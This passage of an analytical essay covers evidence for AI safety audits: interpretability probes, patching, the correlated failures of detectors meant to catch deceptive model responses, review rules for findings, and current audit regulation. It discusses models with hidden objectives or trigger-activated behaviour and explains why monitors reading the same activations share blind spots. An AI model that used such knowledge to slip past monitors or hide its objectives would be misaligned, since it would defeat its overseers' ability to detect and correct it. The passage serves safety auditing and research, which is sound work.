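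Evidence from development can also support safety claims. Feakins and colleagues observe that engineers don't consider an aircraft safe merely because test planes have not crashed. They also rely on decisions made throughout design and production. The equivalent for AI would include records of the training data and of what training rewarded. Such records can rule out some of the ways a hidden objective might have arisen, though they can't prove that there isn't one.

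### Should audits require internal evidence?

Seth and Sankarapu want auditors to have internal evidence because behavioural tests can't support claims of absence. They propose adding this evidence to voluntary pre-release checks instead of requiring it by law, because interpretability methods are immature.

Their pilot starts with a claim that an outside verifier can test on new examples, such as that a model reliably refuses detailed requests for help with making biological weapons. The developer supports it with refusal rates and three internal results:

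- A probe detects the relevant prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.95.
- A patching experiment finds components whose removal reduces refusals by at least 1.5 standard deviations.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows that the probe's direction, or the circuit, emerged during that training.

The verifier repeats the work in a secure computing environment, within a fixed compute budget, and publishes the outcome even if the original results don't replicate.

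This protocol would be a valuable test of whether outsiders can reproduce internal evidence, but it would not close the gap that motivates it. It excludes claims that nobody can check on examples, such as "no hidden objective". Ordinary testing can already bound the sample claim about refusals. The AUROC requirement is also too lenient for a monitor that must raise few false alarms, because a detector with a high AUROC can still miss most deceptive runs when false alarms are strictly limited.

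Seth and Sankarapu recognise that the proposal could replace one kind of weak assurance with another. If the pilot can't make internal evidence reproducible enough, they want governments to ask developers to support narrower claims. That advice already makes sense for hidden objectives, where no current method can support the broad claim.

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, had argued more strongly for internal evidence. They called internal transparency a basic requirement for aligned systems and wanted developers to build models that log which circuits produced each decision, so that auditors, insurers and certification bodies could check them. They also warned of "explanation theater", meaning persuasive accounts that fail under scrutiny. Their proposal runs the same risk, because if several circuits with few shared edges can produce the same behaviour,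 a log that names one of them may look more definitive than it is.

Other researchers expect less from interpretability. Seth and Sankarapu report that Nanda and others at Google DeepMind have moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to more pragmatic uses. The pragmatic argument is that neither internal nor behavioural methods are likely to be highly reliable for very capable models. A deceptive model may control what it says, and superposition and reconstruction errors limit what anyone can learn from its activations, even if it isn't hiding anything. Interpretability is still worth using because it may catch some failures that other methods miss.

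The evidence so far fits this modest position better than a blanket requirement. The strongest guarantees cover small models, single layers or narrow claims. In tests on models with planted behaviours, methods that used only prompts and answers often did at least as well as methods that used model internals. Internal evidence adds less when it fails in the same cases as the other evidence.

### When several methods fail together

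An Anthropic essay on "putting up bumpers" calls for many "largely-independent lines of defense" against misaligned models, including interpretability audits, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring after release. The benefit of combining methods can be large. If two detectors each miss 10% of deceptive responses and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. More generally, if each has a miss rate m and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

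P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m = 10% and a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%. With a correlation of 1, the second detector adds nothing.

Detectors that read the same activations can share a blind spot. Suppose that in 5% of deceptive responses, the activations follow the same distribution as in honest ones. No combination of detectors reading those activations can tell these responses from honest ones. If the combination raises a false alarm on 1% of honest responses, it also flags 1% of these deceptive ones and misses the other 99%. Its overall miss rate is therefore at least 0.05 × 0.99, or about 5%, however many detectors the auditor adds.

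Seth and Sankarapu describe the results in their pilot as independent lines of evidence, but they have not tested this independence. The comparison before and after training may reuse the direction that the probe found. If it does, and the probe has learned to recognise role-play instead of refusals, the comparison will show when the model learned to represent role-play. The two results will then agree, but both will be wrong about refusals. Patching is a better check because it tests whether the patched part affects the model's behaviour, but it will have the same error if researchers use the probe to choose what to patch.

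Two detectors are less likely to fail for the same reasons if one reads the model's activations and the other reads its answers than if both read the same activations. For example, a model might write a convincing lie while its activations still represent the truth. But both detectors will miss a behaviour that appears only after a trigger that nobody tested.

Auditors can measure how often two detectors fail together, instead of assuming their failures are independent, by running both on the same known deceptive responses and counting how often both miss. If this never happens in 300 independent cases, the joint miss rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, however correlated the detectors' misses are. If each detector missed 1% of cases, independence would imply a joint miss rate of 0.01%, and auditors would need about 30,000 cases without a joint miss to establish that limit. The deceptive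 responses would also have to resemble those the auditors are worried about.

### Rules for grading findings

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* groups attribution maps, feature tracing and formal proofs together as mechanistic evidence. This class is too broad to indicate how much weight a result deserves, since a proof can certify a bound, while there may be no agreement on what an attribution map should measure. The paper's criteria for evidence quality are more useful: independence, coverage, recency, reproducibility and representativeness. For instance, an auditor might reproduce a probe's score exactly but still reject it as out of date because the developer has since updated the model.

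*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for a system of review that continues after publication. Its main example is two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of a network trained on group operations. A third study later found that each was partly correct, but that differences in method prevented a direct comparison.

Lan and colleagues want researchers to post replications, negative results and criticisms on a shared platform and use them to develop guidelines. Their starting suggestions include:

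- Follow a probing result with an intervention.
- Repeat patching with several sets of prompts and report how much the outcome varies.
- Check whether an SAE feature fails to activate on examples it should cover.
- Test steering on varied benchmarks.
- Run the method on random models or scrambled labels and confirm that it does worse.

They also propose software that traces each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it, and alerts users if any of these turns out to be wrong. This would be especially useful for safety cases, which can stay in use long after their evidence has become doubtful. For example, if a case relied on a certificate with an estimated error bound and an attack broke that bound, the software would immediately flag every claim that depended on the bound.

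Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. Review rules can catch known mistakes, such as a missing control, but following them doesn't show that a result holds for inputs that nobody tested or proved anything about.

The person who makes the final decision also has to understand the result. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that a well-written safety case used to be good evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system, but that time pressure and AI-generated documents have made it weaker evidence. They want decision-makers to state why their understanding is sufficient and then be tested on whether they can explain the case, predict the effects of a change, and challenge the case's weak points. They have designed such tests but not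 yet tried them.

Barrett and colleagues also ask authors to list each simplification in a safety case and explain why it is "true enough" for the decision. The assumption that models store features as directions is a good candidate for this list. It may be true enough for choosing which experiments to run, but not for concluding that a feature is absent.

### What current rules ask of auditors

The EU AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to "correctly interpret" the systems' output. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the Act does not define how accurate an interpretation must be or how to verify it, so even a saliency map (a picture of which inputs mattered) could satisfy the requirement under a permissive reading. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish reports on catastrophic risk and to disclose critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it does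 not require an outside audit before release.

Seth and Sankarapu examine seven sets of rules most closely, including SB 53 and the EU act's provisions on general-purpose models with systemic risk. In all seven, they classify the accepted evidence as model behaviour, sometimes with supporting documents. A developer can therefore comply without giving a verifier access to activations. They checked only some of the rules against the original legal texts, so details of the others may need correcting.

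Newer rules give outside auditors a larger role. Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Six companies promised in the voluntary White House Accord to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. A duty to hire an auditor does not by itself determine which internal evidence the auditor should examine or what result would be good enough.
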